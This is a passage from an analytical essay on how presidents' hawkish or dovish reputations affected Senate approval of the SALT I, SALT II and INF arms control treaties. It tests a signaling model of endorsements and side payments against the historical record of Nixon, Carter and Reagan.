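| Dove | The deepest cuts the pivotal senator accepts, even if the deal is unsafe | The president has a credibility gap |

The most hawkish president reaches no deal, and only the most dovish has a credibility gap. The three types in between can get a safe treaty approved on their own word, so a moderate dove is as credible as a hawk, as in Cukierman and Tommasi's model. Of these three, the moderate dove gets the deepest cuts, without giving up anything extra for them.

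A dovish president whose endorser is more hawkish than the pivotal senator can propose modest cuts, which the endorser will support and the Senate will certainly approve. If the president proposes deeper cuts without an endorsement, the senator must sometimes reject them even when they are safe, because a president who could always count on approval would have reason to propose unsafe treaties too.

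#### Why a bought endorsement still counts

A dovish president can also win endorsements through side payments, which are concessions on other matters, such as a larger weapons budget. The ratification premium is the additional side payments that a dovish president must make to get a treaty approved.

In the model, an endorsement can persuade other senators even if the president obtained it with a favour, because the endorser knows the facts and would demand a larger favour to support an unsafe treaty. Suppose the endorser is the hawk from the example and the treaty is the one that cuts American spending to 3.5%. If the rival complies, the endorser loses about 0.014 from the treaty, so a small favour is enough. If the rival cheats, the endorser loses about 0.152, more than ten times as much. A pivotal senator who sees the endorser accept the smaller favour can conclude that the treaty is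 safe.

Winning the pivotal senator's support with a direct offer would be harder. Because that senator can't check whether the treaty is safe, the president would have to offer more than any president with an unsafe treaty would.

The argument requires the pivotal senator to see the concession made to an endorser and to have some idea of how large it should be. That is a lot to ask, because endorsers may hold out for reasons unrelated to safety. In the model, legislators from the other party benefit from denying the president a victory, and this partisan motive has the same mathematical effect as extra hawkishness. A large concession may therefore mean that the treaty is dangerous or only that the endorser's party wants the president to fail.

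The concession a president makes to win an endorsement also has to look like a judgement about security. A new bridge in the endorser's home state would make the endorsement worthless, so presidents usually offer extra defence spending. The rival might object to that spending, but the model excludes that possibility by assumption. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note that Moscow does not seem to have protested against the defence increases Carter offered.

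### What SALT I cost Nixon

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas against incoming missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *211. Editorial Note*. The Interim Agreement limited launchers for offensive missiles for five years. According to Oyos (1996), in *Jimmy Carter and SALT II*, it allowed the United States 1,710 launchers on land and at sea and the Soviet Union 2,348. Nixon's officials defended the Soviet lead in launchers by arguing that America led in long-range bombers and in missiles with several warheads each, neither of which the agreement limited.

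Of the two SALT I agreements, only the ABM Treaty needed the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Department of State (1972) described the Interim Agreement to Nixon as "limited in scope and time", and he submitted it to both houses of Congress as an executive agreement, which needed only simple majorities. The Senate approved each agreement by 88 votes to 2, and the House approved the Interim Agreement by 329 to 7. The Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that most resembles SALT II, therefore did not need the two-thirds Senate majority that SALT II never obtained, though it won far more than two thirds of the vote.

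Nixon tried to reassure the hawks rather than rely on his reputation alone. Before the Moscow summit, he told Kissinger that talking to them was the administration's "priority assignment". He asked Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, to assure conservative senators and opinion makers that "the President is not being taken in" and that the military supported him. During the summit, Haig warned that the Republican right would cause real difficulties, but added that "they have nowhere else to go". His remark points to an advantage unrelated to information, which is that conservatives who disliked the agreements could hardly defect to the Democrats in an election year.

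Nixon made concessions to win support for SALT I, mostly to the military. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded new weapons at the last minute. The administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to raise other defence spending. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway", and Nixon had requested more money for Trident before he signed SALT I.

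The promise gave the Chiefs more than it required Nixon to give up. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film critical of the second treaty, the man who had chaired the Joint Chiefs in 1972 said the inequality in SALT I had deeply concerned him. He had supported it because of Nixon's "firm commitment" to modernise America's nuclear forces. So a hawkish president may also have to make concessions to win support for arms limits, but these are often policies he already favours.

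#### Jackson's amendment

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, spoke for the hawks of both parties. He rejected the argument that better American technology made up for fewer launchers, because the Soviets could catch up. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes him as insisting that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers". He proposed an amendment calling for equality in any later agreement. The administration came to support the amendment only after the Foreign Relations Committee had approved SALT I without reservations. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*.

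Kreps, Saunders and Schultz find it remarkable that Jackson accepted Nixon's promise to correct the imbalance later. That is fair evidence of trust, since few hawks would have accepted the same promise from Carter. But it also let Nixon get his agreement in 1972 and leave the next negotiators to obtain equality from Moscow. Nixon replaced many officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, partly to please hawks, which again suited his own inclinations.

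### How Carter lost his first two endorsers

Ford largely corrected SALT I's unequal limits at Vladivostok in 1974, where he and Brezhnev agreed to equal ceilings of 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with multiple warheads. But Ford did not complete a treaty, and Kissinger admitted that disagreements within the administration were partly to blame.

Carter took office in January 1977 and used his inaugural address to promise a step that year towards eliminating nuclear weapons. He had campaigned on cutting $5–7 billion from the defence budget, and he soon cancelled the B-1. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, later called that decision "politically costly" because people took it as proof that the president was soft on defence. Nixon had promised the Joint Chiefs the B-1, among other weapons, in return for their support of SALT I, so some of what hawks later demanded from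 Carter was compensation for its cancellation.

Two months into Carter's presidency, the Senate had a chance to express its doubts about him when it voted on Paul Warnke, his nominee for chief arms negotiator. Critics thought Warnke too soft on Moscow, and the Senate confirmed him by 58 votes to 40. Platt (1982) points out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* that the 40 opponents were six more than it takes to defeat a treaty.

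Platt, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, also reports that polls in 1977 and 1978 found that the main influence on public attitudes to SALT was low confidence that the negotiators would protect American security, which mattered more than views on the military balance. This is almost exactly the credibility gap that the theory predicts, and it existed before there was a treaty.

Carter first tried to win Jackson's support. He kept Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, Jackson's choice, as the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, and Vance promised to brief Jackson's subcommittee every two weeks. Carter also included several of Jackson's ideas in a proposal for deep cuts that Vance took to Moscow in March 1977. Brezhnev's government rejected the proposal at once, and critics then judged every later, more modest draft against it. Rowny resigned just before the Vienna summit, and Jackson compared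 the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, looked more promising because he had helped Carter win approval for the treaties that returned the Panama Canal to Panama. Yet in 1978 Carter campaigned for Baker's Democratic opponent, who was attacking Baker for his votes on the canal. The next spring, the White House turned down Baker's offer to mediate between it and sceptical moderates. In May 1979, two of Carter's aides predicted that Baker, who hoped to run for president in 1980, might support SALT II but would demand "a huge and well-publicized price". On 27 June he announced that he would oppose the treaty. Platt acknowledges that Baker might have done so however Carter had treated him.

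The Joint Chiefs were easier to win over. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny recalls that under heavy White House pressure, all but the head of the Marine Corps endorsed SALT II as a "useful but modest step". Similar support had helped Nixon a great deal, but Carter still needed a senator's backing.

### Nunn's price

Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, was a respected expert on defence. Carter's advisers believed he might be one of the few senators who could effectively counter Jackson. Lawton Chiles of Florida explained why colleagues would follow someone like Nunn: "SALT is incredibly complicated. It hurts your head." Nunn had some doubts about verification but cared most about the defence budget.

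In late July 1979, Nunn said he would support the treaty in return for a substantial increase in defence spending. On 2 August he and two colleagues wrote to Carter asking that defence spending grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3%. Phyllis Schlafly's *The Cost Argument and SALT II*, a critique by a conservative campaigner, quotes what appears to be the same letter and names Jackson, who had already rejected the treaty, as a signatory.

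Carter had publicly refused on 27 July. Agreeing would also lose him support on the left. In March three senators who favoured disarmament, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, had urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons it did not cover. By September Nunn seemed to want more. In a budget debate (Congressional Record, 1979), he said even 5% growth "will not be sufficient", though it would allow great strides.

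Under the model, senators could have taken rising demands as a sign that the treaty was becoming less safe, or equally as hard bargaining by someone who knew how badly Carter needed him. They could not have determined which explanation was right from the public record.

Carter offered part of the increase in early October and the rest on 12 December. In his *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* (Carter 1979), he said he would ask for over $157 billion in funding authority for the 1981 financial year. This meant real growth of more than 5%, and growth would average more than 4.5% over five years. The plan met the request in the August letter when measured by funding authority, but outlays, the money the Pentagon would actually spend that year, would grow by a little over 3%, much as before.

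Time's *Getting Tougher* judged that the increase had improved the treaty's chances. On 17 December, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about America's "ongoing slippage" against the Soviet Union. Eight of the 19 were Democrats. Carter's reply, published as his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter 1979), thanked them for commending his defence programme and predicted prompt ratification. Since 34 votes could defeat the treaty, losing most of this group would have endangered it.

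Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. He had announced the defence increase without waiting for a vote on the treaty, and he did not withdraw it when the treaty stalled. This fits awkwardly with the model, which assumes that the treaty and the side payment go through together or not at all, because the hawks got the increase and Carter got nothing in return. The increase may not have been wholly a side payment, since Carter presented it as a response to the Soviet build-up and to the hostage crisis in Iran.

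Nunn also fits this model poorly as an endorser. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz place the players using a score based on all their roll-call votes, which puts Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator. An endorser in that position should back a safe treaty without demanding anything in return. The most likely explanation is that Nunn was more hawkish on defence than on other subjects, but then the main piece of evidence for a bargain with an endorser depends on his reputation rather than on the roll-call score.

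### Whether Carter had the votes

Dan Caldwell, a political scientist who wrote a book on the ratification debate, concluded that the Senate would have approved SALT II had it voted in "middle to late August" of 1979. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz rely on this judgement to argue that Carter came close, and that a dove can succeed if he gives senators enough in return for their support.

The timing weakens this evidence for the argument. In mid-August Carter had just refused Nunn's request, and his concessions were still two to four months away. If the treaty would have passed then, either senators expected him to give in, or he didn't need to make all of those concessions. The Senate couldn't practically have voted that month anyway, because Congress was in recess.

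At the end of August, news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and the Senate delayed its hearings. Intelligence analysts eventually concluded that the unit had been there since 1962 and was probably training Cuban soldiers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in November by only 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee adopted a report by Jackson that called for major changes. The Christian Science Monitor's *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, an opinion piece by opponents of the treaty, gives the vote as 10 to 0 with 7 abstentions. Nunn voted against releasing the report, and observers thought he was leaning towards ratification.

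Rowny disagrees with Caldwell. In an oral history, he put the treaty's support at about 55 votes and said it had been "dead in the water for several months" before the invasion. He was not a neutral source, since he had resigned to oppose the treaty. The historian Oyos takes a position between the two, that the outcome was "too close to call" by the time of the invasion.

Oyos's conclusion seems the safest. In November 1978 Carter's staff calculated that they needed to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators, and there is no sign that they did. The White House was planning a vote for early spring, so in December many senators still had no reason to commit. SALT II shows that a dove could bargain seriously for a treaty, but it doesn't show that the bargaining would have won the Senate vote.

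### What else had changed since 1972

The simplest alternative explanation is Soviet conduct. Nixon sold SALT I when relations with Moscow were improving. By 1979 the Soviet Union and its Cuban allies had intervened in Angola and Ethiopia, and Moscow had been building up its forces for more than a decade. This can fit the model, since every endorsement is harder to win when the rival looks less trustworthy, but Soviet conduct would have made SALT II harder for a Republican to sell too.

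Most of the fall in public support for the new agreement came before news broke of the brigade in Cuba. Platt cites polls by NBC News and the Associated Press in which support dropped from 72% in April 1979 to 50% in July and 43% in September. At least two thirds of respondents in Harris polls throughout these years still favoured limiting nuclear weapons, so people were losing faith in this treaty, or in the president who had signed it.

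SALT II also differed from SALT I in that it covered bombers as well as missiles, restricted some improvements to weapons, and needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. By Jackson's test of equal ceilings, though, it was the better agreement. Hawks had accepted unequal ceilings from Nixon but resisted equal ones from Carter, as one would expect if the president's reputation mattered.

Hawks answered that America's lead in multiple warheads had made SALT I's unequal numbers tolerable in 1972, but that by 1979 the Soviets were closing that gap with large missiles that the United States could not match under the new treaty. In *SALT I Revisited* (May 1979), the Heritage Foundation complained that Carter was reusing Nixon's arguments for SALT I. Senators disappointed by SALT I would have been warier of its successor whoever signed it. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz reply that Ford had left a nearly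 complete treaty. But Ford never had to find 67 votes for it, so nobody knows how the Senate would have received a SALT II from a Republican.

Strom Thurmond, a Republican from South Carolina, supported SALT I in 1972 but opposed SALT II, and his case shows how hard it is to separate objections to Carter's character, the treaty's terms and Soviet behaviour. In September 1979, he put a speech into the Congressional Record that listed the weapons Carter had cancelled or delayed. It also cited Warnke's appointment, the Panama Canal and the amnesty for men who had avoided the Vietnam draft, none of which affected what the treaty allowed. The speech also objected to the Soviet Union's 308 heavy missiles and its gains in Africa and Asia.

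Oyos argues that Vietnam and Watergate made senators less willing to defer to any president, and that Carter himself was politically weak, with approval below 40% during 1978. Nixon, by contrast, was heading for a landslide in the summer of 1972. The public had not necessarily turned against arms control, however. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys and found that attitudes to arms control divided more along party lines after Vietnam, but concluded that this division had not caused arms control's failures.

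Platt blames poor management above all. In October 1977, Vance could not answer detailed questions about his own negotiating position, and Nunn asked who was in charge. John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio, asked for a simple chart of how the United States would verify each limit. He waited more than half a year for it and eventually opposed the treaty. For most of the period, officials told the public that SALT II was a modest step towards a better agreement, which drew attention to its defects and bored its natural supporters. Platt thinks the Senate would have been easier to persuade if Carter had finished the treaty in the autumn of 1977, when he nearly did.

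A hawk could have made all these mistakes, so they weaken the comparison with Nixon. But they probably hurt Carter more than they would have hurt a hawk, because senators who trusted a president's toughness would have needed Vance's answers or Glenn's chart less. The two explanations overlap, and we can't tell from one failed treaty how much each contributed.

### Reagan keeps Carter's limits

As a candidate, Reagan had attacked SALT II. In a Harris poll soon after his election in November 1980, 64% of Americans agreed with him that the treaty should be scrapped. He never asked the Senate to approve it, but his administration largely kept to the treaty's limits for almost six years, as Carter had done after shelving it.

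Some of Reagan's allies did object. St. John (1982), *Senators challenge president on SALT*, reported in *The Washington Times* that July that four senators who supported him had sent him a letter of warning, and that others in Congress planned to fight what they called a "de facto ratification". The article predicted a bruising battle, but the limits stayed in place. Reagan's conduct suggests that hawks could accept the terms of SALT II when a president they trusted was applying them. It is weaker evidence about ratification, because he needed no votes to keep observing existing limits and could drop them at any time.

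Reagan dropped the SALT II limits on 28 November 1986, when the Air Force put one more B-52 bomber into service than the treaty allowed. The administration argued that Moscow had violated the agreements and that the limits did little to restrain Soviet forces. In response, 57 senators, ten of them Republicans, signed a letter urging Reagan to return to the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II*. The organiser thought he could have found more signatures if so many senators had not been travelling. The letter had ten fewer names than the 67 votes Carter had needed for the Senate to approve the treaty.

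## Reagan and the INF Treaty, 1981–1988

On 8 December 1987, a year after he dropped the SALT II limits, Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the White House with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since March 1985. They agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of intermediate range, a deeper cut in one kind of weapon than anything Nixon or Carter had negotiated. The Senate approved the treaty the following May by 93 votes to 5. This is the strongest case for the claim that hawks can sell arms limits that doves cannot, because Reagan had made his name attacking the Soviet government and the treaty, unlike Nixon's trip to Beijing, needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

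### What the treaty did

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate. When the first missiles arrived in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva.

The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the deadline of 1 June 1991. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) gives the numbers for each side:

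| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

The INF Treaty let both governments reuse the warheads from the eliminated missiles on other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Alan Cranston, a Democratic senator who supported the treaty, said it would eliminate only 4% of the superpowers' nuclear warheads. But the missiles mattered more than one would guess from that figure, because a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Gorbachev once called these missiles "a gun pressed to our temple".

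Under SALT, each country had monitored the other mainly by satellite. The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections, allowing each country up to 20 a year at short notice at listed sites. American inspectors also moved to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where a factory had assembled the SS-20, and Soviet inspectors moved to a missile plant at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked very similar to the SS-20. Moscow therefore agreed to open the SS-25's shelters so that American satellites could see inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. American inspectors eventually watched the destruction of all 1,846 Soviet missiles, by the Federation of American Scientists' count. Senators who had waited months in 1977 and 1978 for an explanation of how to verify SALT II got a much better one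 for the INF Treaty.

### A hawk who hated nuclear weapons

Anticommunism brought Reagan into politics, beginning with a fight over communist influence in Hollywood. In 1976 he ran against Ford for the Republican nomination as a critic of détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, and at his first press conference as president he called détente a "one-way street", as Goldfien recounts. He then presided over the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. In March 1983 he told an audience of evangelical Christians that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire" and "the focus of evil in the modern world".

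Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and historians now largely accept that he meant it. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, argues that Reagan always saw the arms build-up as the way to reach disarmament. He had attacked SALT II because he thought Moscow would cheat and because the treaty limited the growth of arsenals without reducing them. In November 1981 he publicly proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Most arms control experts thought this either naive or a clever way to avoid negotiating. Haig, by then secretary of state, opposed it inside the administration because he thought Moscow would never accept it.

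When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 that all countries give up nuclear weapons by 2000, some officials wanted to call it a publicity stunt. Reagan refused. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, told his arms control staff that the president "thinks it's a hell of a good idea". That October, at a summit in Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev seriously discussed eliminating their nuclear weapons. They failed to agree because Reagan would not accept Gorbachev's limits on testing the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the planned US shield against missiles.

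Kenneth Adelman, who directed Reagan's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called him an anti-nuclear hawk. Adelman later admitted that when Carter spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons, conservatives had thought it "the stupidest thing we'd ever heard". Then Reagan, their own hero, said more extreme things and could not be stopped. Adelman thought the Reykjavik discussions belonged in "fairyland" but stayed in his job. His account is useful evidence about the hawk's advantage because it compares reactions to much the same idea from two presidents. Such conservatives tolerated talk of abolition from Reagan, though he did not persuade them that it was sensible.

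Reagan fits the economists' argument poorly, because it assumes a reluctant hawk and he had wanted this agreement for six years. Anyone who took his talk of abolishing nuclear weapons seriously had some reason to discount his signature, much as senators had discounted Carter's. Few people did, so he kept his reputation as a hawk while holding views on nuclear weapons that most hawks thought absurd.

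Reagan did not want just any deal, however. When the Geneva talks were near collapse in October 1983, he wrote in his diary, "We can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet." In Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's model, he looks more like a moderate dove than a hawk. A moderate dove wants deeper cuts than the Senate will accept, but not unsafe ones. Kissinger and other American visitors told the Soviet chief of staff in February 1987 that Congress would never have ratified what Reagan had discussed at Reykjavik. In the model, a moderate dove is as credible as a hawk, so Reagan may have deserved the trust he received, though not for the reason most people trusted him.

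Some scholars think Reagan changed his mind in office. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* reviews a book by the political scientist Beth Fischer, who dated the change to a speech of 16 January 1984 in which Reagan stressed the common interests of the United States and the Soviet Union. Gorbachev did not take power until fourteen months later, so he cannot have caused it. Fischer considered whether Reagan was moderating his policy for the 1984 election, which would fit the theory that a hawk gains votes by moving to the centre. Granieri thinks Reagan changed his tone more than his aims, and notes that Fischer has since revised her view.

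### Conservatives turn on Reagan

Conservatives began attacking the INF Treaty before it was signed. In the spring of 1987 Kissinger lobbied Reagan to give up the zero option. The cover of Buckley's *National Review* for 22 May read "Reagan's Suicide Pact", and the issue carried an essay by Kissinger and Nixon, who feared that without the missiles, western Europe would be vulnerable to larger Soviet conventional forces. Nixon thus opposed the best example of the saying he had inspired, "only Nixon could go to China". Yet in July 1986 he had encouraged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a more dovish president, according to Goldfien.

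Nixon and Kissinger knew enough to judge the terms themselves, and Reagan's reputation did not sway them, as the theory would predict for well-informed people. But few of the experts wanted to wreck the treaty once Reagan had negotiated it. The Los Angeles Times' *GOP* predicted that Kissinger, Haig and Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the UN, would mostly oppose attempts to block ratification because they saw such attempts as pointless and divisive.

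Activists were less restrained. On 3 December 1987, five days before the signing, Reagan said in a television interview that some of the treaty's critics had, deep down, "accepted that war is inevitable". The next day Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a lobbying group, and Richard Viguerie, who raised money for conservative causes by post, announced an "Anti-Appeasement Alliance". Phillips called the president "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", and Viguerie said Reagan had changed sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. Unredacted's *The Conservative Caucus in 1988 Reagan Is Chamberlain* (2010) describes an advertisement the Caucus paid for in 1988 that likened Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who appeased Hitler.

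Phillips also called Reagan "a weak man with a strong wife and a strong staff" who read out speeches for Shultz and other moderates. The attack was clever because a hawk's signature reassures people only if the decision is really his. Critics who could not deny Reagan's record therefore had to argue that somebody else was now making the decisions, though Phillips may not have thought of it in these terms.

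The alliance was much smaller than its publicity suggested. It began with about 25 members and hoped for 200 or 300. Its leaders had also been skeptical of Reagan before the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Sparks Disagreement* pointed out that Viguerie had backed two other candidates for the Republican nomination in 1980 and that Phillips had long complained that Reagan was not conservative enough. Losing the *National Review* was more serious, since it had supported Reagan throughout his rise.

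Republican politicians worried the White House more. At the time of the signing, Vice President George H. W. Bush was the only candidate for the 1988 Republican presidential nomination who supported the treaty; the others opposed it or would not commit themselves. Jack Kemp, a congressman from New York, had attacked the coming agreement in June in *INF Arms Control: Imperiling NATO's Future* (Kemp 1987). Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he needed to study the text. On 4 December he challenged Reagan in person over the suggestion that the treaty's critics did not understand it. The candidates were competing for conservative votes, so the hesitation among Bush's rivals shows that Reagan's endorsement had not made the treaty politically safe for an ambitious Republican to support.

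The wider public was friendlier. On the eve of the signing, twice as many Americans had a favourable view of Gorbachev as an unfavourable one, and 60% thought him different from earlier Soviet leaders. In January 1989, 71% approved of Reagan's handling of foreign policy and relations with Moscow. These figures are not broken down by party, and Gorbachev's popularity would have helped a Republican or Democratic president, so the polls do not show how much Reagan had to do with the public's friendlier view.

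Reagan's general credibility was low when the final negotiations began. In late 1986 Americans learned that his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. That December he noted in his diary that 60% of people did not think he was telling the truth. If his reputation helped the treaty a year later, it was his reputation for being tough on communists, not for being honest.

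#### How his supporters used the record

Republicans presented the treaty as a product of the build-up. According to a 2012 article in The Foreign Service Journal, they wanted a success that would illustrate Reagan's theme of "peace through strength". Caspar Weinberger, the hawkish defence secretary who had championed the zero option in 1981, left office in November 1987. When reporters suggested he had resigned in protest at the treaty, he called this "ironic, because I had proposed the treaty in the first place". The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The Republican Right Is Wrong* reminded Reagan's attackers that he was the most conservative president in more than half a century.

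Reagan relied heavily on the treaty's terms to argue for it. In his *Radio Address to the Nation* before the Senate debate, he called the inspections "the most stringent in arms control history". Because he had a good deal of evidence to offer besides his reputation as a hawk, it is hard to know how much that reputation added.

### Ninety-three votes to five

Democrats had won control of the Senate in the 1986 elections, so Reagan needed them even to get a timely vote, but their support was secure. "Liberal Democrats are coyly praising the President", The Spectator (1987) reported from Washington. The House, which had no formal role, endorsed the treaty by 393 votes to 7. The Joint Chiefs of Staff offered no serious opposition, according to Granieri. American negotiators had kept a group of senators informed throughout the talks.

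Howard Baker, whose endorsement Carter had failed to win, was now Reagan's chief of staff. He spent the last days of the debate bargaining with Senate leaders over the timing of the vote and then prepared to carry the ratification papers to Moscow.

Hearings opened in January 1988. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, called the treaty "an engraved invitation to cheat", according to Papers Past's *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*. He also attacked it from the left, arguing that the warheads would survive and Moscow could aim them at America. Time's *Missiles* reported the administration's answer that the United States had itself insisted on keeping the warheads, partly to avoid a shortage of nuclear material.

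Senators checked the treaty's details even though a hawkish president had vouched for it, and they found real faults. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees raised questions about the inspections, and Shultz had to go back to Geneva to settle them with the Soviet foreign minister before the final debate could start.

The opponents then tried to change the text, which would have forced new negotiations. On 18 May Helms argued that the treaty was invalid because Gorbachev held a party post, not a government one, and lost 91 to 6. Steve Symms of Idaho tried to delay the treaty until Moscow complied with SALT II, and lost 89 to 8. Their best result on the text came on 23 May, when 26 senators supported an amendment on missile stages by Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, according to Voteview (1988). After ten failures Helms told reporters, "I would admit that I am licked" (Los Angeles Times,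 *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*). That evening an attempt by Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, to exempt cruise missiles with conventional warheads won 28 votes, fewer than the 34 the opponents needed to defeat the treaty.

The administration's hardest bargaining was with the treaty's supporters. A few years earlier, it had reinterpreted the 1972 ABM Treaty to permit tests of SDI. To prevent another such reinterpretation, Democrats added the Biden Condition, first drafted in the Foreign Relations Committee, which bound the president to the meaning he and the Senate had shared when the Senate consented to the INF Treaty. Twenty Republicans supported it. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried twice to weaken it and lost by 67 to 30 and 64 to 33. The Los Angeles Times described the condition as what the administration had to accept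 to get a quick vote. Reagan, in his *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1988), still doubted that it was constitutional.

Even Reagan made a side payment. Carter had made his in defence spending, whereas Reagan gave up some freedom to interpret treaties, a concession to Democrats who already wanted the INF Treaty. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's model does not account for this bargain, because in it concessions go to hawkish endorsers. The model does correctly predict that a president with Reagan's reputation would not have to offer hawks new weapons to win their support.

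On 27 May Helms, Symms, Wallop, Hollings and Gordon Humphrey, a New Hampshire Republican, cast the only votes against the treaty. Supporters had expected about ten. By then Dole was working with Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader, to get it through the Senate. Dole called it "really America's treaty", and Byrd praised "the steadfastness of NATO".

### What Moscow gave up

The main rival explanation for the 93 votes is that the Soviet Union offered terms few senators could refuse. Gorbachev made most of the concessions, and he made them quickly:

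| Date | Soviet concession |
|---|---|
| October 1986 | At Reykjavik, Gorbachev stopped demanding that British and French weapons count and accepted cuts to missiles in Soviet Asia, provided that the United States limited SDI |
| 28 February 1987 | He separated INF from SDI and long-range weapons |
| March 1987 | He proposed inspections at any time and place |
| 14 April 1987 | He agreed to include shorter-range missiles, among them the new SS-23 |
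| 23 July 1987 | He accepted a ban covering Asia as well as Europe |

The treaty became possible in February, when the Soviet Union stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to SDI, which Reagan had refused to accept. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the change to a memorandum of 25 February from Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's advisers. Yakovlev wrote mainly about American politics. He argued that because the Republican right was strong and Reagan's term was running out, Gorbachev should settle INF first if he wanted a treaty with Reagan on long-range weapons. The Politburo agreed the next day.

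Soviet officers hated the April concession most. Their SS-23 had a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit, but the Soviet Union now had to destroy 239 of them. Gorbachev made the offer to Shultz while Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, was out of the room. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In late May a West German amateur pilot landed a small plane in the middle of Moscow, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Goldfien argues that Gorbachev could treat his generals this way partly because he faced no voters whom they might turn against him.

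Washington and its allies made concessions too. NATO ministers endorsed a ban on both classes of missile in June 1987, despite Thatcher's doubts. On 26 August Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, promised to scrap his country's own Pershing missiles after a private plea from Reagan. Reagan also overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. But the Soviet Union was ready to go further than the United States on inspections, and it destroyed more than two missiles for every American one. Hawks who had complained for years about the numbers in SALT I had no such complaint about the INF Treaty.

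### Whether strength or protest produced the offer

Conservatives answer that Gorbachev gave way because Reagan had made the arms race too costly for him. Edwards (2020), in *How Ronald Reagan Won the Cold War*, credits Reagan with a deliberate plan to win. Rowny, who worked for Reagan after resigning over SALT II, thought after Reykjavik that "six years of firmness and patience" were producing results.

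Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American pressure had influenced them. "We were not afraid of SDI," he said in 1999, and his aide Anatoly Chernyaev thought American rhetoric and armaments had perhaps played "no role whatsoever". The historian Melvyn Leffler quotes both men in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) and largely believes them, though he admits that many other Soviet officials and officers said the opposite. Gorbachev's later account is too simple. In March 1986 he urged the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI", which strongly suggests that some Soviet leaders were, and seven months later he let the Reykjavik agreement fail over it.

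The timing counts against SDI as the cause of the treaty. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Soviet leaders had lost much of their fear of SDI by early 1987, because their own scientists doubted it would work and two summits had built some trust. Gorbachev separated INF from the other arms issues only after that, so SDI seems to have delayed the treaty more than it helped. The Pershing II is a much more plausible cause. Soviet leaders badly wanted it removed, and the United States could not have traded away missiles it had never deployed.

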